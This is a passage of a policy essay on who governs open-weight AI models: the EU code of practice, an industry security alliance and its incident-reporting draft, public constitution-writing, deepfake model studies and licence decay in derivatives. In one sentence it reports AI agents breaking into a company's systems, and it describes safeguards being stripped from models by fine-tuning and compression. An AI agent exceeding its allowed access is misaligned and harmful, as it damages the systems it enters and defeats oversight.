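The list of harms did change. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that signatories had to assess. The third, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that a code was narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess:

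- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over what they find. A developer might never examine whether its model helps people forge messages from schoolteachers. Large companies had lobbied for a narrower code, but this doesn't prove they caused the change. The chairs may have thought the science of measuring discrimination by general-purpose models was too immature.

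No participant could veto the text. The Commission and a board of national representatives assessed whether it was adequate, and the Commission could have written its own rules if the text wasn't. But developers could refuse to sign, and the chairs knew that a code without signatures would achieve little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

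Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a developer from the AI Act. Meta still has to show that it complies, but without an agreed method for doing so. The law therefore weakened the companies' best bargaining tool, the threat to walk away.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, has no such legal backing. Its members develop and share tools for protecting AI systems, and it has begun to propose rules for handling accidents. Early participants included IBM, CrowdStrike, Palantir, SpaceX and Hugging Face, according to Semafor. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems earlier that month.

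Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that by October the Alliance listed more than 100 companies, but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Three of those four have released open-weight models, so the Alliance lacks some of the developers with the most influence over such models. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the group.

Anthropic stayed out because it disagreed with the Alliance's premise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons and wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. In its launch statement, Nvidia had urged policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones. An organisation that considers some open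 releases too dangerous would have little reason to join. If the Alliance's members later agree that openness is good for safety, that will be partly because people who doubted it did not join.

Nvidia openly sought to influence governments. Mark Weatherford, its head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference in Prague that the company was trying "to get in front of this conversation" about new laws. Companies are entitled to lobby, but this aim makes the Alliance partly a lobbying campaign as well as a forum for writing rules.

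On 2 September Nvidia handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many open source projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the move in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. He had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and he expected other companies to contribute more readily if they didn't think Nvidia was in charge.

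The Linux Foundation now controls who can join the group. Weatherford said that it had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to vet, and that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this". Vetting is sensible for a group that may handle details of unrepaired security flaws, but somebody has to decide who is untrustworthy, and the members could see a harsh critic of theirs as a security risk.

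The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites "industry, researchers, and government partners" to join. It doesn't mention civil society or explain what membership costs, who votes, or how the group decides on proposals.

### Who would decide on SAFE?

The Alliance's first important proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They published it on 4 August for public comment before any adoption. People can discuss the draft and submit changes to the text on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

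The draft compares SAFE with a NASA scheme in which pilots and others confidentially report aviation safety problems. Participants would preserve evidence such as the instructions an AI agent received, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they would also have to tell people about an incident within set times, such as 72 hours for customers. SAFE would look for recurring failures and publish ways to prevent them. For example, it might recommend that a test system block an agent's internet access by default.

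Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) described SAFE as requiring companies to disclose certain incidents. The requirement would apply only to companies that chose to join, so one with something embarrassing to hide could stay out. The Linux Foundation presents SAFE as a way to learn, not to assign blame or enforce rules. Confidentiality should make more companies willing to join, but it also makes it hard for the public to see whether members act on what they learn.

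The drafters recommend independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the proposed members: model developers, deployers, business customers, security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, government and standards bodies, and companies that provide hosting, testing, cloud services or tools. The list covers a broad range of organisations that might suffer or investigate a cyberattack, but it has no obvious place for a teachers' union or a fraud victims' group, even though SAFE would deal with incidents that harm people outside the industry.

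Anyone can suggest a change to the SAFE draft, but the Alliance hasn't explained who accepts or rejects suggestions. If the companies that wrote the draft do, they have consulted the public but kept the power to decide.

### Paying for a vote

OSERA, another Linux Foundation project, suggests how the Alliance might work. It was set up in July 2026 to raise money to repair software that banks and other financial companies depend on. The Linux Foundation's *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets out who pays and who votes.

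| Class of member | Yearly fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Premier | $100,000 | One each |
| General | $15,000 to $90,000, depending on number of employees | One for every five members, with a minimum of one and a maximum of three |
| Associate (approved non-profits, open source projects and government bodies) | Free | None |

Each representative on OSERA's board has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. General members have at most three representatives, however many members join, so four Premier members can outvote them. If 100 small companies joined at $15,000 each, they would together pay $1.5 million a year and have three votes, while the four Premier members would pay $400,000 and have four. The board selects the General members' representatives from the nominees, rather than letting the members elect them. Board meetings are private unless the board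 decides otherwise.

These rules make sense for a fund that spends its members' money on software they all use, but they would be much harder to defend for safety norms. A charity representing people whom a model might defraud could join for free, attend general meetings and take part in projects, but it couldn't vote on the board. The Linux Foundation's neutrality protects companies from being dominated by a rival, which doesn't by itself give other people any power over those companies. The Alliance may adopt different rules, and publishing them could settle much of the doubt.

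The AI Alliance, a separate group that supports open AI projects, also links power to money. Any individual who does substantial work on a project counts as a "collaborator", but "members", which share in governing the whole Alliance, must be organisations that commit to sponsoring a major part of its programme. At Apache, by contrast, individuals earn votes through their own work, and employers can't buy votes for them.

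The AI Alliance releases its own models under Apache 2.0. If a project's leaders think a model is dangerous enough to need use restrictions, they have to ask the board or its delegate for an exception. The volunteers who trained the model could warn about the danger but could not change the licence themselves.

### The Columbia Convening

A group that doesn't try to make binding rules has less need to decide who votes. On 19 November 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco to discuss how to make open models safer. The participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government. Working groups had spent about six weeks preparing.

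The Columbia Convening produced a research agenda, a survey of tools for deploying open models safely, and a review of filters that catch harmful content. In the 2025 proceedings, Camille François and colleagues argue that openness can improve safety because outsiders can inspect a model, repair it and adapt its protections to their own cultures. They also identify serious gaps, such as a shortage of safety tests in languages other than English and weak defences against attacks on AI agents.

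The organisers chose whom to invite, so the participants' support for openness is weak evidence that people in general share it. The participants' list of technical gaps is more persuasive, because anyone can check whether a good test exists in Polish or Thai. Participants could add a problem to the list without winning a vote, and they could avoid deadlock by turning a disagreement into a research question.

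The proceedings rightly acknowledge that the communities most affected by AI's harms have too few ways to take part. A body that writes rules couldn't leave that problem for later research, as a convening can. The participants' conclusions didn't oblige any developer to change a model, and the organisers hadn't asked any developer to promise to do so.

Mozilla has used the same approach with training data. It and EleutherAI gathered about 30 people who build open datasets, and the group wrote a guide together. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, Baack and his co-speaker Kasia Odrozek describe the framework behind this work, which would give people who supply data some control over its use. Odrozek argues that every dataset reflects decisions about what to include and who gets to choose. Open projects can at least let people see and dispute those decisions. But Baack points out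 that open projects still depend heavily on tools developed by large AI companies, which gives those companies influence whether or not they attend meetings like this one.

### Do these bodies represent whoever can afford to attend?

The common criticism that multi-stakeholder bodies represent the people who can afford to turn up is, taken literally, only partly true of the cases here. Joining the Initiative's forum or the EU's working groups was free, and OSERA doesn't charge approved non-profits. Time is a bigger barrier, as is the price of a vote in some bodies.

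Suppose a charity has two employees who work on AI, and they spend a total of 60 hours on each draft of a code, reading it, consulting the charity's members and writing comments. Three drafts take 180 hours, or four to five weeks of one person's work. A company with 50 policy staff could do the same amount with little effect on its other work. It could also follow the Alliance, the AI Alliance and several standards committees at once, while the charity would have to choose among them.

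Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise much more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost one developer $10 million and save a million people $20 each, or $20 million in total. The developer would spend $100,000 to fight the rule, but nobody else would spend more than $20 to support it, and most people would leave the work to others. A body that consults only organised groups may therefore hear only from the developer.

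Free membership wouldn't solve Olson's problem, because someone would still have to be paid to notice the rule, explain it to the million people in this example and argue on their behalf. The EU could have paid small civil society groups for the hours they spent on the code, as courts in some countries pay the costs of people who can't afford a lawyer. This would have helped groups that already exist, such as unions, more than people who have never thought of themselves as a group.

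Defenders' best argument for these bodies is that they bring in the organisations able to carry out the rules. A teachers' union could write an excellent rule against imitation but have no means of training a model to follow it. Companies that helped write a rule may also understand it better and have less excuse for ignoring it. Several leading developers have signed the EU's code, whereas the Initiative's definition has not stopped Meta from using the word "open" as it likes.

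But the objection to giving experts extra votes applies here too, since being able to carry out a rule doesn't entitle someone to decide what it should achieve. The EU's chairs could have held private workshops on testing methods while still debating the list of risks in front of everyone.

The argument also depends on the right companies taking part and on what happens if they leave. The EU could press Meta to meet its legal duties even after Meta refused to sign. If a developer declines to join SAFE, the Alliance can only carry on without it. A voluntary body has to keep its members happy, so it is likely to be weakest on the rules they would find expensive.

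For the invented project, a council with a chamber for outsiders would be better than a vote among contributors. A teachers' union could take a seat and would probably explain well what forged messages can do to a career. But it would represent only some of the million people the model could imitate, and nobody outside the union would have chosen it.

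## How can people who neither build nor use a model be represented?

The outsiders in the invented vote have real counterparts. Strangers have trained image models on photographs of many people, almost all of them women, with no sign that the women agreed. Most of the people pictured had no part in making these models and would never want to use them. Under the all-affected principle, they would have one of the strongest claims to a say.

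### Deepfakes on Demand

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how easily people can download tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. Most of these tools are derivative models. To make one, someone trains a small add-on, called a LoRA, for an open-weight image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, using photographs of one person. Because the original weights don't change, the training takes little computing power. Online guides suggested that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer were enough.

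For a broad count, the researchers collected every model variant tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a hosting platform popular for image models. They found 34,439 variants, downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. They also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, left out the little-used ones, and checked the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women.

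Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity variants, 97 depicted women, mainly actors and musicians. But some targets were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A few uploaders published a large share of the variants. One had published 975, while about half of the uploaders had published only one.

These figures are only a rough guide to the harm, because the count relies on uploaders' own tags and nobody knows how many images each download produced. Uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy", but Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave them a reason to avoid that tag. The researchers made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not see privately shared models. During the project, one of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which makes its own image models.

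### Ordinary people as targets

More recent evidence suggests that most targets aren't famous. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group AI Forensics put its own image-editing tools on Hugging Face. The tools didn't advertise sexual content. They recorded what people asked for and returned an error message instead of an image.

The tools received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in one week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody in a photograph (about 655 requests, or three in five of all requests). Of the people in those photographs, 95% were women, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person.

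A language model classified the requests and the researchers checked a sample. They couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. The people who visited a few decoy tools in one week also may not be typical of Hugging Face's users.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found a different pattern on Civitai, where people can pay others to make images or model variants. Of 4,847 such requests between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 were for depictions of real people, disproportionately female celebrities. The tools probably explain some of the difference. Training a variant takes effort, so people tend to do it for someone many others want to see. An image editor needs only one photograph, which could come from a classmate's social media page.

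Famous actors have agents, lawyers and unions to represent them, but a schoolgirl whose classmate uploads her photograph has none of these and may never learn that he did it.

### Complaining afterwards and refusing beforehand

The people depicted could complain to the platforms. Hugging Face let anyone report a model, and Civitai had a form for people who wanted their likeness removed. But Hawkins and colleagues describe no comparable way to contact the maker of a variant, and they found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined.

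A right to complain helps people only if they know a model affects them. If the people depicted in Civitai's celebrity model variants had found one in 20 of them and had all of those removed, more than 32,700 would have stayed online. Removed models may also reappear elsewhere. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users re-uploaded 5,000 variants to Hugging Face after Civitai banned models of real people. Civitai had acted under pressure from payment processors, which had far more power over the company than the women depicted did.

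Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms could demand evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. People could then block models of themselves without having to find them first. This is the best arrangement where it works, because they need neither a vote nor a representative. It would need an exception for political satire, because politicians could otherwise block satirical models of themselves.

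A right to block works for a model that depicts one named woman, but not for a general image editor. The editor isn't made to depict any particular person, so its developer would have to ask everyone who has ever been photographed. If any one of them could block the whole tool, she could stop strangers from restoring their grandparents' wedding pictures. Somebody therefore has to decide, on behalf of people whom nobody can list in advance, what the editor may do.

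### Collective Constitutional AI

One option is to ask a cross-section of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country's population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match by race with their recruitment firm's tools.

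They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because their pilot studies without the screening had produced poor data. This was practical, but it gave no say to people who have never heard of chatbots, who are the clearest example of outsiders.

Participants used Polis, the online polling tool that Community Models later adopted. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after at least 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For instance, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report crimes, because changing its principles would not enable it to do so.

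Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the proportion of each group that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. If 95% and 70% agree, the score is only 0.665, even though a large majority of each group agrees. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

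The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, a model uses such instructions to compare pairs of answers, and its choices become the training feedback. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

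### What the public's rules changed

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the two models' scores differed by less than half a percentage point. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement on disability. Human raters found the models equally helpful but rated Anthropic's version slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer Anthropic's version in about 53% of comparisons.

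The models also responded differently when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer. But the public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. That makes sense, since people can hold strong views and still not want a chatbot to express them.

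The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated the question. A participant who persuaded everyone to adopt her rule therefore couldn't check whether the model followed it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that forms its own opinion group, as in Community Models, but a very small minority can still be outvoted. Suppose ten of the 1,002 participants had been victims of deepfakes, and all ten opposed a statement that everyone else supported. About 99% would still have agreed with it. The ten might have had far more at stake than the others, but their votes would have counted the same.

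### Who else has asked the public?

Other developers have asked members of the public about their models, but none promised to do what people said.

| Developer | Who took part | What they considered | Did the result bind the developer? | Were the weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Principles for a chatbot | No | No |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat people | No | Yes, for its Llama models |
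| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Which answers to contested questions were best | No | No, for the models behind ChatGPT |
| Apertus, 2025 | A small survey of Swiss residents | A charter that the developers had drafted | No | Yes |

Anthropic later added one of the experiment's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The experiment did influence the constitution, but Anthropic chose which idea to keep.

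Meta held its Community Forum on Generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, to show whether discussion had changed their minds. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could use earlier conversations or behave like a human, as long as it told people. A second forum in 2024 put questions about AI agents to people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

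This method gives people more time to think than Polis does and is better suited to weighing a serious harm to a few people against a small benefit to many. But the first forum was about talking to chatbots, so it mostly treated participants as users.

OpenAI asked people to rank several answers to difficult questions and explain their choices. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. It published these decisions, so participants could dispute them. Meta gave its users nothing comparable when they sent requests about Llama.

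### Switzerland's charter

Apertus is a family of open-weight language models that two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. These public institutions published the training data and methods as well as the weights. One might expect the rules for the models to be unusually democratic, particularly since Switzerland holds national referendums several times a year.

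The researchers wrote the Swiss AI Charter themselves, drawing on values associated with Switzerland's political system, such as neutrality and the search for consensus. They used it in post-training to judge possible answers to controversial questions. They also surveyed some Swiss residents, who strongly supported its principles. But people usually support principles like respect and avoiding harm when they see them listed. The survey would have been a harder test if it had asked what the model should do when two principles conflict.

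Public ownership still has advantages. Swiss taxpayers can complain to their elected representatives about a federal university, and anyone can read the charter. Neither helps people outside Switzerland much. The developers trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages so that people around the world could use it, but hardly any of those people had a say in what counted as a neutral answer.

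### Why general-purpose models are hard to govern this way

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that exercises like these run into a "participatory ceiling". Participants can comment on how a model behaves, but they can't decide whether a company builds it, what data goes into it or who may use it.

One reason they give is that companies have little to gain by sharing control, especially when the law doesn't hold them liable for downstream harm. The other is that a model meant for everything gives people nothing specific to discuss. A teacher can say whether an AI tutor's mistakes would confuse her pupils, but she has no special knowledge of whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for every possible use.

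Suresh and colleagues therefore propose a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and its applications. Organisations in one field would share data, tests and rules there, and individual products would build on them. In their example, patients' groups want medical transcription software to understand people with different accents. One group might collect recordings of African American speech and identify risks in maternal care, while another does the same for an Asian American community. The groups pool their recordings to train and test a shared model. Each hospital then decides with its own patients and staff whether to use it.

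This is a more promising place for affected people to take part, because they can talk about what they know. It fits the Collective Intelligence Project's later conclusion that shared rules suit schools and hospitals better than personal chatbots. But all three examples that Suresh and colleagues describe, including the medical one, are hypothetical.

A similar layer might help with image editing. Victims' groups and children's charities could maintain a list of requests that every image-editing tool must refuse, along with a filter that small developers could add to their products. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that only 3% of the popular Hugging Face tools they audited had code to check their outputs, and none checked users' requests. Seven of the nine image-editing models they tried complied with a request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture.

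The proposal works less well when the user causes the harm. A hospital has a reason to adopt the patients' tests because it wants accurate transcripts. But a man who wants to make a fake nude image of a colleague will want to avoid the charities' filter, and with open weights he can run the image editor without it. The shared layer would give outsiders influence over ordinary products, where many people would otherwise find such tools, but not over private copies.

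### Seats and advocates

A project could reserve a seat on its governing board for an outsider. If the board has nine members and decides by majority, the outsider can lose every vote eight to one. She can still see test results that the public can't, raise problems while there is time to fix them, and explain publicly why she disagreed. The board could also let her suspend a decision until the others answer her objections in writing, which would give her some power without a veto.

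Deciding who should sit there is harder. An actors' union would be an obvious candidate, since actors are frequent targets of celebrity models and the union has staff and lawyers. But most people in AI Forensics' experiment weren't recognisable, and the union would have no particular reason to think about schoolgirls. Sahoo and Chhawacharia, who want affected communities to be able to veto high-risk uses of AI, admit they have no clear method for identifying legitimate representatives.

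The case for using advocates is strongest for children. They can't vote or sign contracts, and adults shouldn't ask a twelve-year-old victim to sit on a committee and describe what happened to her. Courts often appoint someone to speak for a child's interests, and people accept this even though the child didn't elect that person. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to adults who don't know that someone has used their photographs.

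AI Forensics has in effect been such an advocate. It told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them, and its researchers then argued publicly that the company was responsible for the tools it hosted. In July 2026 a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the findings and asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed image-editing tools before making them public. Few of the women in the photographs could have prompted such a letter on their own. Nobody had elected AI Forensics, but it had published evidence that others could examine, and an elected politician could decide whether to pursue the matter.

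An advocate with a permanent role would need stronger checks, because she might come to represent her funders or her own opinions. The developer shouldn't appoint her, since it could choose someone agreeable. Instead, a panel of randomly selected people could appoint her for a fixed term and replace her if she stopped consulting the people she was supposed to represent. She should also have to publish whom she consulted and where they disagreed. For example, victims of deepfakes may well disagree about whether to ban an editing model or put a filter on it.

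### Whose panel, and whose questions?

A national panel is a poor way to represent people abroad, particularly when the model is available everywhere. A world panel is possible, but it would have few members from small countries. A panel of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would include about 42 Americans and one Swiss person. The organisers could add more people from small countries, but they would then have to decide how much each country's views should count.

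A panel's country matters more for some rules than for others. People in most countries would probably agree that an image editor shouldn't undress a stranger in a photo, so an American panel may reach much the same answer as an Indian one. They are less likely to agree on whether a model should insult a religious leader or make fun of a president. A developer could use one panel for the first kind of rule and panels from several countries for the second, and publish the differences between their answers instead of averaging them.

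Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote most of the statements, so the complaint that panels only answer their sponsor's questions is partly unfair to it. But Anthropic and its partner had already decided that the result would be a list of principles for a chatbot. They also selected the statements with the most agreement, and Suresh and colleagues point out that this removed controversial ones, such as those about whether the AI should put individual or collective good first.

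This way of selecting rules is a serious problem for outsiders. Suppose a panel contains 700 people who enjoy editing photographs and 300 who don't use such tools, and they split into two opinion groups along those lines. If 95% of the non-users but only 60% of the users support a rule against altering pictures of strangers without their consent, the rule scores 0.57. A statement needed 0.723 in Anthropic's experiment, so the rule fails even though 705 of the 1,000 people support it.

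## Does a safety norm survive when a model is repackaged?

A rule adopted by vote may not hold after the model is released. Suppose the invented project votes to remove its model's ability to imitate named people. It trains the model to refuse such requests, forbids such imitation in the licence, and explains both measures on the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model. It then puts the weights online, where repackagers can find them. A repackager is anyone who republishes a model, changed or unchanged, under a new name, format or licence.

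### From release to product

A developer that releases a model's weights loses some control even if nobody modifies them, because the filters in its app stay on its servers. The official app for DeepSeek-R1, one of DeepSeek's open-weight models, interrupts or overwrites answers on politically sensitive subjects, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). People who download the weights get only the model's trained tendency to avoid these subjects.

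Few people can run a very large model as its developer published it, so many use a compressed copy. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A copy with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 takes up about a quarter of the space. It usually answers much as the original did and probably refuses most of the same requests, but somebody has to test it to be sure. Some compressed copies differ from the original on purpose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes compressed versions of R1 whose makers set out to remove its political refusals.

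Suppose a games studio then fine-tunes the invented project's model on its own scripts. This could accidentally weaken the model's refusals, as in the research that Tse and colleagues cite. People can also remove safeguards on purpose. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes tests in which the Financial Times and the safety group Alice found that this can be done quickly and cheaply.

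The studio's model card may describe its scripts and little else. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The studio's card could easily omit the explanation of why the project banned imitation.

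Next, a hobbyist merges the studio's version with another model by combining their weights. If only one of the two refused to imitate people, she can't know whether the merged model will refuse until she tests it. She must also obey two licences that may conflict. The GPL, a software licence that some model developers use, forbids adding restrictions, while the project's licence might require her to pass on its ban. Merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative, according to Laufer and colleagues, so this problem affects relatively few models.

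If someone else uploads the merged model unchanged under a new name, its refusals stay the same, but the new page may not mention the project or the ban. Hugging Face's records of which model came from which depend on what uploaders declare, so the project can't use them to find the copy if this uploader doesn't name the parent model.

Finally, a company builds the renamed model into an app for writing messages. The company can add its own filter against imitation, or instruct the model to play any character a customer asks for. Most customers will never see a model card. The company could label the app's output as AI-generated, but Tse and colleagues point out that anyone who runs open weights privately can leave such labels off.

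Real families of models can be just as long. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over several generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's release. The makers of the other 128 started from somebody else's version, which might already have lost or gained a rule.

### Repackagers as intermediaries

A few repackagers reach a large share of the people who download open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day.

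A separate analysis covers only models created in the last year of the data, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Three groups that mostly convert models into more convenient formats, called lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of these newer models. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, while DeepSeek had 9.6% for the models it published itself.

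Compression is also becoming more common. Longpre and colleagues examined a smaller sample of the most popular models by hand and found that quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Download counts don't show how much people used each model. Four of the nine researchers worked at Hugging Face, which has an interest in how people see its platform, but outsiders could not have obtained such detailed records without the company's help.

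These groups mainly aim to make models easier to run, so they have no obvious reason to weaken refusals. They could even help the invented project, since asking three groups to copy its model card and test its refusals would be much easier than asking thousands of users. But the groups don't have to agree, and nobody who voted on the ban chose them. They decide which version of a model to convert and what to write on its page, which may also leave out the licence. In the same sample, models without a documented licence accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025.

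### A ban that derivatives must carry

The licence for BLOOM, the model that BigScience's volunteers built, is designed to keep use restrictions in place when the model is repackaged. Anyone may share the model or make a derivative, but whoever passes it on must impose the same restrictions on the next person. The licence for Google's Gemma models similarly requires people who share Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

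The idea resembles copyleft, which requires people who share a modified program to let others modify it too, but a BLOOM-style licence passes on prohibitions as well as freedoms. If the invented project used such a licence, the games studio could charge for its version and add its own terms, but its licence would have to include the ban on imitation. The hobbyist would then have to include the ban in hers.

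If the studio left the ban out, it would break its agreement with the project. The hobbyist's position would be less clear, because she never agreed to the ban and may not know about it. The project could argue that she had no right to copy the weights without accepting its terms. That argument depends partly on whether copyright protects weights, which is unsettled.

The project could check fairly easily whether public derivatives include the ban. A program can compare the licence on each page with the parent's, if the uploader has named the parent. Enforcing the ban is much harder. To stop one person, the project would have to learn that they were forging messages on a private computer, show that a renamed and merged model was originally its own, and pay lawyers in whichever country the person lived.

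Enforcement is more likely when an organised group stands to gain from it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Danish Rights Alliance forced Books3, a dataset of pirated books that circulated under a permissive licence, to be withdrawn in 2023. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Authors and publishers had money at stake and organisations to represent them. A volunteer project would spend money enforcing its ban and get little back. A schoolteacher who had been imitated would have a strong reason to enforce the ban, but she isn't a party to the licence. She might sue for defamation, but she could do so whether or not the ban had survived.

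### How often do licence terms survive?

A model made from another model usually keeps the same licence, but many of those licences had few conditions in the first place. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and models made from them, and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of pairs. If 85% of models kept their parent's licence at each step, independently of earlier steps, about 52% would still have the original licence after four steps.

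Licence changes generally went from restrictive or commercial licences towards looser ones. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, and 84% of all changes followed it. Developers who replaced Gemma's licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's ban on generating pornography. More than 60% of the licences that developers reported were Apache 2.0 or MIT. The overall 85% therefore includes many models that never had use restrictions, so it probably overstates how well such restrictions survive.

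Restrictive terms survive much less often when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept the 136,375 projects whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They then used software to identify each project's licences and compared these with the model's licence.

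By one count, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 85% of these violations, a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or BLOOM's, ended up in an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application that kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's licence-checking rules to the same links, they found violations in only 3.2%. They consider their own figure more accurate because the EU's rules were written for ordinary software and ignore the special conditions in AI licences. That is reasonable, but their figure may still be too high. An AI-specific licence usually lets a programmer choose another licence for her own code, provided she includes the model's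 terms. Many programs also download the weights from Hugging Face when they run instead of containing them. A programmer who does this might not be redistributing the model, so she may have broken no rule.

That defence doesn't help the people the restrictions protect. Someone who uses the finished program is unlikely to visit the model's original page, so she may never learn that the developer prohibited what she is doing.

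The follow-up by Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Among the chains in which all three had a recognisable licence, AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has an AI-specific licence, which 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a recognisable licence had dropped. The 4.2% is ten times the earlier figure, but the samples differ because the newer one includes only models whose developers declared their training data, which make up just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face.

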